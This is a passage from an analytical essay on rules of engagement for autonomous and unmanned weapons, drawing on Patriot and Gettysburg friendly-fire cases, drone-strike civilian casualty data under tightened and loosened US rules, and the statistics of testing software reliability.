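The Patriot cases look more like failures of delegation, because the software supplied the wrong identification. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. An engineer told him that the manufacturer had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft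 and mistakes are much more likely.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step. The Army came out of the war confident in the mode and then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble.

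In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It had no role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft, because its software classified one as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where the other was flying. A limit on target types, such as the first clause of the invented rule, works only as well as the software that sorts objects into those types.

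The first of the two was a British Tornado returning to base on 23 March. Both men aboard died. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry that *Machine Failing* quotes. The inquiry found that the software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, when it should have covered only those that Iraq might have. It also thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew had followed the self-defence ROE, which the inquiry judged too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

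Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting nobody.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode and track missiles, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready. This was a sensible improvisation that kept release authority with a person. It failed about a week later, when interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile turned on its own seeker to search for the ballistic missile, but hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

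The standby order would have been safer if preparing to fire and firing had required separate commands. Anyone drafting rules that rely on such a safeguard for an autonomous aircraft has to know exactly what the software will do when someone removes it.

Very few errors were enough to make Patriot's record look bad. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles:

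wrongful engagements per sortie = 2 / 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000

wrongful share of all engagements = 2 / (9 + 2), or about 18%

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% unacceptable. The figure was so high because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, the same kind of imbalance that made a missing transponder reply poor evidence over Vietnam. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 0.2%. The automatic protocol was designed for heavy attacks of that kind, and the Board thought it a poor match for a war with so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles.

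After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in a campaign, withdrew their authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from the war. This did no harm because Iraq had no more missiles to fire, but a commander who did the same against a better-armed enemy could lose a base full of people.

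Later changes were more moderate. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. In a 2003 briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded crews' skill at tracking other air traffic. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, the head of air defence artillery, was concerned about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". Despite these changes, Hawley found in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script.

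The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley's analysis suggests this would be hard to carry out, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within a minute. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the software's mistake. Requiring human approval in the ROE does little if crews have learned to approve whatever the software proposes. Hawley also calls for crews who expect the system to be wrong sometimes, training on difficult cases, and designers who let users test the system while it can still be changed.

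### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships there more than 200 times since October 2023. In the early hours of 22 December, after the carrier's first strikes on Yemen, the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. Gettysburg then fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it. The other missile passed a plane's length or two behind its target.

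Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation. The ship's equipment for reading transponders had been failing for weeks, and Link 16, the network on which ships and jets share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. Sailors on watch believed both systems were working. They also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged the returning jets "unknown" and then took them for Houthi missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown them otherwise.

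Other safeguards were weak that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that the radar aircraft overhead had a fault. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning the day's strikes.

The investigation attributes the shots to the captain's decision and does not attribute them to an automatic mode. It found the decision wrong given all the information available to him and, as quoted by Task & Purpose, "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the incident. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little training together and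 a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors speaking up when a superior is making a mistake.

The case also shows how slowly a veto can work. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have vetoed the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute of each other. In the earlier example of a supervisor watching an autonomous aircraft, a veto took 17 seconds, assuming the supervisor was alert and had one clear picture and one decision to make.

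The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including a transponder problem that affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives. It has not made any punishments public. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour.

People on the Vincennes misread sensors that were working correctly, whereas those on the Gettysburg trusted equipment that was not working properly. Drafters can help with the second problem by making the rules for engagement depend on the state of the equipment. For example, if the transponder reader is known to be faulty, the crew might have to ask the carrier by voice before firing at an unknown contact near the carrier's landing route. Requiring this check for every unknown contact would be too dangerous for a ship under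 missile attack, and no such rule helps if nobody reports the fault, as happened on the Gettysburg.

### Weapons that commanders held back

The United States has also built weapons that search for targets by themselves. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, says the military let these weapons search only a set area for a set time and attack only the types of target stored in their software's library.

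CAPTOR, a mine that the Navy introduced in 1979, operated in the easiest conditions for an automated weapon. It was anchored in deep water, did not target surface ships, and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Almost no civilian submarines operate in such places, and friendly crews knew where the minefields were. Once the Navy had laid and activated a CAPTOR, nobody needed to approve its attack.

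The Tomahawk anti-ship missile faced harder ones. The Navy introduced it in the early 1980s and fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing there, it flew a search pattern over the area that the ship could have reached since launch. At a range of about 460 km the flight takes roughly half an hour, in which a ship doing 30 knots can move 29 km in any direction:

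search area = π × 29², or about 2,600 square kilometres

That area is nearly nine times the size of Zone K, and in many seas it would contain merchant ships. The Navy never used the missile in combat. Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM* dates the missile's withdrawal to 1994 and says the Navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land.

The Navy's reasons for withdrawing the anti-ship Tomahawk are less certain than writers on autonomous weapons sometimes suggest. Neither Seaforces Online nor CNAS gives a reason. The Soviet fleet it was meant to sink had ceased to be a threat, and the 1991 Gulf War had shown how useful Tomahawks were against land targets, which is probably enough to explain the decision. In Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a retired naval officer recalls that commanders were reluctant to fire such a missile without knowing what it would find. That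 helps explain why a captain might not have fired it, but it does not establish that the Navy withdrew it because of ROE or fear of hitting the wrong ship.

The evidence is better for LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that the US military developed after the 1991 war to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about half of Zone K), and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but CNAS says the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area or time grew. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would have added cost and a connection that an enemy could attack.

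Britain's Brimstone missile is an example of a weapon whose permitted use varied from place to place. The original version, in service from 2005, used radar to search for armoured vehicles after launch, comparing the returning signals with stored patterns. The crew could limit the search to a chosen area, and the missile would destroy itself if it found no target. It was designed for use against columns of tanks, but in Afghanistan the targets were more often pickup trucks and small groups of fighters, with civilians nearby.

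Defence publications commonly report that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to guide the weapon, which ruled out the original Brimstone. Outsiders cannot check the wording, but the account fits Britain's rule that crews had to expect no civilian casualties. A crew could hardly expect that without knowing which vehicle the missile would select. In 2008 Britain urgently paid for a version with a laser seeker as well as the radar, so that the crew could mark one vehicle and keep the laser on it until impact.

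The radar-only missile remained available, and in September 2011 British Tornados over Libya reportedly fired about two dozen of these missiles together at an armoured column in open country. The column was the kind of target the missile was built for, and there was little else nearby for it to hit. Neither the missile nor its software had improved between the two wars in a way that would explain the change in its use.

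### Whether the people involved trust these weapons

Like commanders, the troops who call for air strikes have been cautious. For *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed several hundred American ground controllers and observers who direct strikes near friendly forces, and interviewed some of them. Respondents strongly preferred crewed aircraft, especially when friendly troops were under fire, and were more willing to accept unmanned aircraft when no friendly troops were at risk. Many felt that a pilot overhead shared the danger and would understand the urgency.

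The aircraft were remotely piloted, so the controllers were comparing two human pilots, one of whom was far away, and not reacting to software that chose targets. A drafter can use their answers as evidence about confidence, but not about which aircraft hits the wrong people more often.

Officers' views of AI are also mixed. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed students at American war colleges, most of them experienced officers. He reported for West Point's Modern War Institute in January 2024 that officers could distrust AI-enabled weapons and still support their use, and that their trust depended partly on human oversight.

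Lazarski expected ROE to relax as people became used to unmanned aircraft. The Patriot cases suggest that familiarity is a poor reason to relax them. Patriot's crews trusted it more after 1991 because it had seemed to succeed, and that trust helped cause the shootings of 2003. The ground controllers may have made the opposite mistake by distrusting aircraft that could watch a target for longer than any fighter. Neither group based its level of trust on a measured error rate.

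### How far the defensive cases carry over

The conditions in these cases differ more than the software does.

| Weapon and use | Time for a person to decide | Where it could attack | Others at risk nearby | What commanders allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot against ballistic missiles | A minute or less | Around a defended area | Many friendly aircraft | Automatic fire, later withdrawn |
| CAPTOR against submarines | Not needed once laid | Around a fixed point | Almost none | Attack without approval |
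| Tomahawk against ships | Half an hour of flight | Thousands of square kilometres of sea | Merchant ships | Deployed, never used |
| LOCAAS against launchers | Minutes | About 160 square kilometres of land | Possibly many civilians | Never fielded |
| Original Brimstone in Afghanistan | Usually minutes | An area set by the crew | Many civilians | Reportedly forbidden |

The usual argument for delegating the decision to fire, that there is little warning, applies poorly to an aircraft that hunts for targets. A ship's captain cannot delay an incoming missile, whereas an aircraft looking for a radar can normally circle, come back later or ask an operator. However, a launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and an enemy may jam the aircraft's link to the operator. Even then, missing a launcher usually does less harm than missing an incoming missile, so the aircraft should need more certainty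 before firing.

A defender also gets evidence from the target's behaviour. Something flying at a ship at the speed of a missile is probably attacking it. A parked lorry gives no such sign, so the software has to decide from its appearance or emissions alone. The supervisor of a ship's guns also usually sits a few metres from the controls and can stop the guns without a radio link.

An advantage of the hunting aircraft is that its commander chooses where to send it. A ship's captain cannot choose who flies past, and Patriot had to work under the busiest airspace of the war. Choice of location made CAPTOR acceptable, and probably the radar-guided Brimstone in Libya too. The ICRC finds that forces today use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and that many of the weapons are fixed in place. It also warns that these limits are loosening.

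Analysts disagree about the lessons of air defence. Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, presents research with Tom Watts on 28 air defence systems and argues that decades of automation have reduced human control to little more than a formality, which would make existing systems a bad precedent. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues, by contrast, that some weapons, such as a ship's defences in autonomous mode, work less well with a person in the loop. CNAS suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented the loss of Iran Air 655.

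Each of these arguments has some support in the record. Faster human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the missile crew lacked information and was not in the habit of doubting the machine. Better displays might have saved the airliner. But the case for removing the person is strongest when a salvo of missiles is minutes or seconds away, and a drafter cannot apply it to an aircraft when there is time to get human approval.

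The failures of earlier automated weapons carry over to unmanned aircraft more easily than the permissions. An aircraft searching for radars could be given an overly broad target description, as Patriot was, or start with everything in its zone labeled as presumed hostile. Its supervisor could believe that a broken transponder reader was working. Those errors occurred even with trained crews on the spot, and people would have fewer chances to notice them in a small aircraft far from its controllers.

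## What strict strike rules have saved and what they have cost

Accident investigations explain why particular attacks went wrong, but not whether stricter rules of engagement save lives overall. Answering that requires comparing many strikes before and after a change in the rules. The best such evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft, because the United States tightened its rules for drone strikes while journalists were counting the deaths.

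### The near-certainty standard

President Barack Obama announced the tighter rules in May 2013, in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. They covered strikes outside recognised war zones, chiefly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, list four conditions for approving a strike:

- The target posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans.
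- Capturing the target was not feasible.
- Officials were nearly certain that they had identified the target correctly.
- They were nearly certain that the strike would cause no civilian casualties.

Under President George W. Bush, officials had needed only "reasonable certainty" and could approve strikes that might kill some civilians. They also approved "signature strikes" on people whose names they did not know but who behaved like militants. Young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp could qualify as targets.

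A drone crew might be certain that its target has walked into a house but have no idea who else is inside. Under the 2013 standard, the crew would have to wait until the target came out and moved away from other people.

The best-known American restriction on drone strikes depended on where the strike took place, so it was not a separate rule for drones. A crewed jet outside a war zone had to meet the same conditions as a drone there, while a drone over Afghanistan did not have to meet them.

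### Civilian deaths in Pakistan

Raman and colleagues used records of US drone strikes in Pakistan that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from news reports and official statements. For each strike they took the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates of deaths. They dated the change in the rules to July 2011, almost two years before the speech, because officials they interviewed said the standard had come into use early. Splitting their totals at both dates gives three periods.

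| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike | Other deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| July 2011 to the speech | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| After the speech | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 5.4 |

Civilian deaths per strike fell by about 95%, while deaths of presumed militants per strike fell by only about 15%. The midpoints behind these percentages are very uncertain. The journalist Owen Bennett-Jones gives the Bureau's range for the years before the speech as 416 to 953 civilian deaths.

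Raman and colleagues used regression discontinuity to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual trend. They fitted one line to the monthly deaths before July 2011 and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The gap was about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike.

This estimate is uncertain. Under the most cautious error calculation, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if nothing had changed in July 2011, and researchers usually want less than 5%. Widening the window from 22 months on each side of the cutoff to 48 shrank the gap to between eight and nine deaths and raised the chance to 14%.

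The choice of cutoff also made a gap easier to find, because the researchers confirmed the date by searching the data for the point at which deaths changed most. Their method also gives extra weight to months near the cutoff. War on the Rocks describes a March 2011 strike at Datta Khel that killed dozens of people at a jirga, a meeting of elders. That strike came four months before the cutoff and could have widened the gap by itself.

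There are other explanations for the fall. War on the Rocks points out that the Pentagon bought more capable drones, hired more analysts and linguists, and trained more operators. Raman and colleagues reply that better equipment still leaves civilians at risk if the rules allow strikes likely to kill them. They also consider whether militants had changed their behaviour, or whether fewer targets were worth a strike because the most dangerous leaders were already dead. They found no sudden drop in strikes or militant deaths in July 2011, which counts against both explanations.

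The standard probably saved lives, since a crew that must be nearly certain no civilians are present will use a better camera differently from a crew without that requirement. But deaths per strike fell in at least two stages, which fits steady improvement almost as well as it fits one change in the rules. The study's estimate that the standard saved 320 people is weaker than its monthly figure because it attributes every improvement after July 2011 to the standard, whatever the cause. The researchers calculated the estimate by giving each later strike the death toll of a randomly drawn earlier one and adding up the differences.

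In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko argues that counterterrorism drone strikes involve no trade-off between protecting civilians and military necessity. The study cannot establish that, because the military disadvantage of a strict rule depends on which strikes it prevented and what the surviving militants did next, and the Bureau recorded neither. Strikes in Pakistan fell from about five a month before July 2011 to two a month after the speech, but nobody knows how much of that drop the standard caused.

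Officials can also meet the standard for certainty and still be wrong. In January 2015 a strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, officials had been nearly certain no civilians were present.

Death counts leave out other harm as well. Using mobile phone data from Yemen, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that US drone strikes drove many civilians from their homes even when the strikes caused no casualties. A rule that forbids only civilian casualties would permit this displacement.

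### The 2009 limits in Afghanistan

Limits on air strikes are more dangerous to one's own side in a war zone, where soldiers under fire call for the strikes. General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009 and the next month issued a tactical directive that sharply restricted air and artillery attacks on houses. Troops could still ask for them in self-defence if they had no other option.

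The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 552 civilian deaths from air attacks in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. The fall is impressive because the war grew more intense over those years. McChrystal's new directive cannot account for the whole fall, because his predecessor had already issued limits and half of 2009 had passed before the directive came out.

The exception for self-defence was a weak point. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz wanted American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. He falsely told the crews that his troops were in contact with the enemy, and he turned down their offer to fly low first as a warning. The bombs killed dozens of civilians who had gathered around the tankers.

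Researchers disagree about whether the limits increased American casualties. Raman and colleagues, citing work by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, write that McChrystal's policy of "courageous restraint" saved more civilians but led to more US casualties. American deaths rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but the American force roughly tripled over the same period and moved into more dangerous districts, so the total is weak evidence of the directive's effect. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, later reported that they had fallen with no apparent increase in friendly casualties.

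The limits may even have protected troops over a longer period. In 2010 Luke Condra, Felter, Shapiro and Radha Iyengar found that insurgent attacks increased in Afghan districts after international forces killed civilians there. A platoon denied an air strike today may therefore face fewer ambushes next month. But a general has to weigh a known danger to particular soldiers against a statistical benefit to others.

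Some of the harm came from officers who restricted fire more than the directive required. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops at Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border. A headquarters refused or delayed the artillery fire and air support they requested, and five Americans died. The directive's exception for self-defence should have covered them, and military investigators blamed negligent leadership. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he kept the limits but forbade subordinate commanders to tighten them without his approval. Conservative rules for unmanned aircraft would need a similar clause, because any headquarters between the Secretary of Defense and the crew may add restrictions.

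### Lewis's comparison of drones and jets

Lewis, of CNA, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, also compared drones with crewed aircraft, using classified records of air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to Geographical Imaginations (2013), a blog on the geography of war, this period came after McChrystal's limits, and drone strikes increased sharply during it.

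Lewis found that an engagement by a drone was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft. The Guardian's *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013) describes drone strikes as ten times more deadly, which is easy to misread as meaning that drones killed ten times as many people. They could not have, because there were so few drone strikes. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* attributes only 294 of the 5,409 weapons that aircraft released in 2011 to drones, or 5.4%. If drones had the same share of engagements, and each was ten times as likely to harm civilians, they would have caused a little over a third of the incidents:

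(10 × 5.4) / (10 × 5.4 + 94.6) = about 36%

When a strike harmed civilians, the number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft, according to Lewis, as quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Drone strikes harmed civilians more often, which suggests that the problem was the choice of target or timing rather than the weapons.

Lewis published the finding in an article with Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian harm. They stressed training and blamed neither the aircraft nor the rules. Holewinski told reporters that jet pilots had lowered their rate of civilian casualties once they had clear directives and training on protecting civilians. Inadequate training is a plausible explanation for a drone force that was growing fast and needed new crews quickly.

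Outsiders cannot check the ratio because the records are secret. Drones and jets also may not have had comparable missions. If commanders sent drones after individuals in villages and jets to help troops fighting in open country, some of the difference came from the targets. The figure also covers only one year of one war, and crews have had much more practice since.

Even so, the finding poses a problem for both sides of the argument about separate rules. Schmitt expected drones to be safer for civilians because their crews can watch for longer, but in that year they apparently were not. Yet the same limits on air strikes applied to both kinds of aircraft, so the remedy was not necessarily a stricter standard of certainty for drones. Better training before crews could fire would have addressed the cause that Lewis and Holewinski identified.

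### What happened when the United States loosened its rules

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive easing the limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the directive gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to attack and widened the range of people they could target. Under President Biden, strikes had typically targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. Military Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* reports that senior officers no longer needed White House approval to attack targets already designated as terrorists. The directive is secret, so the public does not know how much of the near-certainty standard it kept.

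Officials cited speed and freedom from interference as reasons for the change. The Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* quotes a complaint that "Biden-era bureaucracy" was preventing troops from doing their job. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and unintended civilian casualties.

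Hegseth also cut the staff who helped commanders avoid harming civilians. He first asked the commanders what they thought, and none wanted to abolish the programme, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned in a memo that cuts would make its forces less effective by increasing the risk of misidentifying targets. The programme still shrank from almost 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's team from 16 to one. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, *From Promise to Peril*, 2026).

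The clearest figures on what followed come from Yemen, where American forces bombed the Houthis under both presidents.

| | December 2023 to January 2025 | March to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the campaign | 930 air strikes | More than 1,000 targets |
| Civilians killed, by the count that Costs of War reports | 5 | 208 |
| Civilians injured, by the same count | 22 | 341 |

The number of strikes comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the number of targets from a Pentagon statement at the time, and the casualty figures from Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. Strikes and targets are different units, but the two campaigns were roughly similar in size, and the second killed about 40 times as many civilians.

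The Pentagon's own count is lower. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three strikes in Yemen. Another 15 incidents there were still under assessment. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) cites a Yemen Data Project figure of at least 238 people killed in the 2025 campaign. Singh and Ali (2026) report for Reuters that the Pentagon had counted two civilian deaths in all its operations for 2024.

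Two strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths. On 17 April American aircraft bombed the Ras Isa fuel port, killing 80 civilians. The port was the intended target, since the stated aim was to cut off the Houthis' fuel and income, so better identification would not have prevented those deaths. A requirement to be nearly certain of no civilian casualties could have, because civilians work at a port. On 28 April a strike near Saada hit a detention centre for migrants and killed 68 people. The Saudi-led coalition had bombed the same complex a few years earlier, so the United States had reason to know who was inside. The kind of check that Central Command's civilian-protection staff existed to make might have stopped that attack.

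These figures do not prove that the February directive caused the deaths. The second campaign had different aims and targets, and most of the deaths occurred in two places. It is also uncertain whether the directive governed strikes on the Houthis, although officers discussed the group as a possible target when Hegseth signed it. Still, the change was in the direction the official had predicted. The looser approach also did not bring a quick victory. President Trump, frustrated with the lack of progress, halted the campaign in early May, after it had cost more than $1 billion.

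On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to ProPublica, early reports on the military's investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. ROE can require someone to check the age of intelligence, as the invented rule for Zone K does with its six-hour limit on images, though they can't make old intelligence current.

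Official counts may become less useful for judging the rules. Central Command has one person to assess reports from Yemen and Iran, so many incidents could go uncounted for years. The counts also depend on whom the Pentagon regards as a civilian. The Pentagon found that its attacks on alleged drug boats in 2025 killed no civilians, while The Intercept counts more than 120.

The department may now restore part of what it cut. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed reviving the civilian-protection programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders Hegseth had polled supported him.

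### Whether policy for machines becomes law for pilots

DeSon's objection to strict rules would hold even if they saved lives. He asks whether governments should build weapons that guarantee compliance with the law of war, even if they can. To give such a guarantee, engineers would have to turn legal principles into formulas, perhaps by fixing how many civilian deaths count as excessive. Once machines reliably stayed within that limit, critics would ask why human pilots should be allowed to exceed it. DeSon says remotely piloted aircraft have arguably started this process already, by creating demand for more precise attacks and a narrower reading of proportionality. He also fears that the machines would be too complex to suit the mission.

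Public expectations do rise in this way. Law changes less easily, because a practice becomes customary international law only if states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. Governments can prevent this by calling their restrictions policy. The US Department of War, for example, says that the extra protection American forces routinely give civilians is policy and goes beyond what the law demands. In 2025, after more than a decade of near-certainty rules, with some changes between administrations, Hegseth could still loosen them with a signature, which is further evidence against DeSon.

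DeSon's worry is stronger when applied to the duty to take feasible precautions, which already requires more of better-equipped forces. A commander who has an unmanned aircraft that can circle for hours but sends a hurried pilot instead may have to justify that choice. But the pilot still has to take only the precautions that are feasible from the cockpit.

A drafter can reduce the remaining risk by stating in the rule that its limits are policy, apply to one system, and expire on a set date unless someone renews them. But civilians then cannot count on the protection to last.

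### Fleeting targets

The more common complaint is that strict rules are slow. Deptula (2023), a retired US Air Force general, warned an audience of national security lawyers against letting "burdensome and onerous policy and bureaucracy" threaten victory. In 2011 and 2012, according to a leaked study described by CBS News, seven decision-makers, up to and including the president, had to approve a US strike in Yemen or Somalia. They needed two independent forms of intelligence showing that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and a single dissent stopped the operation.

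Much of that delay came before anyone was ready to fire. According to the leaked study, the average wait for the president's approval was 58 days, after which forces had 60 days to carry out the strike. A long debate over whether a man belongs on a list does not make forces lose a target that is in view, but it does harm if he plans an attack in the meantime or if someone equally dangerous, who is not on the list, appears.

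Waiting with the target in view risks losing it, as the Americans found when they had a chance to attack Mullah Omar. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many wrongful strikes it prevents. Suppose commanders propose 100 strikes, ten of them wrongful, and a review stops five of those ten but takes so long that 18 of the 90 valid targets escape. The review is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than 3.6 times as bad as losing a valid target (18 divided by 5). These numbers are invented, and no public source gives real ones for any American campaign, so neither Deptula nor his opponents can show that the delays were too long or too short.

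The complaint that approvals are slow supports letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, but not lowering the standard of certainty. A colonel watching the video can apply the near-certainty test as well as the president can, and much faster. The February 2025 directive both moved decisions to lower-ranking commanders and widened the range of targets, but only the first change speeds up decisions.

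In Ukraine in 2025, both sides often let the crews of small attack drones choose their targets, which they could do in seconds. Having a person with a clear view of the target decide quickly does not protect civilians if the orders are bad. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians in the Kherson region with drones, whose cameras showed the crews whom they were attacking.

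### Jammed links

Jamming is a better argument for loosening the rules, because an operator whose link has failed cannot approve anything. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that 10–20% of attacks by manually flown Ukrainian drones succeeded, compared with 70–80% when software handled the final approach. If those figures are typical, a rule that required an operator to steer until impact would cut hits from about 75 in every 100 attacks to about 15. The software also helps unskilled pilots, so jamming accounts for only part of that loss.

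But with most of this software, the operator still chose the target, marking a vehicle or a trench on the screen while the link worked. The drone then steered itself over the last stretch, where jamming is usually worst. Under the US directive on autonomy, such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, so a drafter can permit it and still require a person to select every target.

Both armies also kept operators in control by guiding drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. By 2025 they were flying large numbers of these drones, often with 10 to 20 kilometres of cable. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it is no use to a jet-powered aircraft hunting radars far behind the front.

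Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 is closer to that case. Agents launched 117 drones from lorries parked near the airfields, and pilots flew them remotely. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and carried on under software control, along planned routes to designated targets. The planners had chosen the bases and studied the aircraft long beforehand, and a bomber parked on a military airfield is hard to confuse with anything civilian. A rule that let drones finish an attack without a link carried little risk to civilians there. The same rule for an aircraft searching roads for missile launchers would be much more dangerous, however badly the enemy was jamming it.

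## What would show that a system is mature

Whether an aircraft should finish an attack without a link depends partly on how often its software makes mistakes. Lazarski never defined the maturity that was supposed to justify looser ROE, but his essay points to three tests: measured reliability, commanders' confidence and public acceptance. An aircraft could pass one of these tests and fail the other two.

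### Reliability, confidence and acceptance

The test results that Lazarski wanted "documented to the world" would measure reliability. On confidence, he wrote that the United States had to persuade people that a robot aircraft would be as careful as a human about where its bombs fell. He tied relaxing ROE most directly to acceptance.

Earlier weapons show how far technical performance, military confidence and public acceptance can diverge. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders were not confident enough to field it. Patriot's crews were very confident in their system after 1991, and that confidence helped to cause the shootdowns of 2003. Public acceptance can change even when the weapon does not. One filmed accident can turn people against an aircraft with a very good record, and a secret campaign may provoke no protest even if it includes many mistakes.

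Lazarski also wanted each unmanned weapon system to undergo scrutiny until the world accepted such systems as a whole. A later model with new sensors and software would then face less testing because people had got used to earlier ones.

Only an aircraft's reliability predicts how many wrongful attacks a looser rule would cause. Confidence in the aircraft matters for other reasons. Commanders don't use an aircraft they distrust, and supervisors who trust it too much stop checking its work. Public approval is not evidence that the aircraft can tell a bus from a launcher, though public opposition may oblige a government to keep strict rules even for a reliable aircraft.

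### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

Suppose that each time an aircraft's software meets a harmless object, it wrongly attacks with probability p. The probability that it gets through n independent meetings without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true error rate is below p need a clean record so long that software with an error rate of p would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

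(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The last column of the table uses the earlier example of an area with 10,000 contacts, of which 9,500 are harmless.

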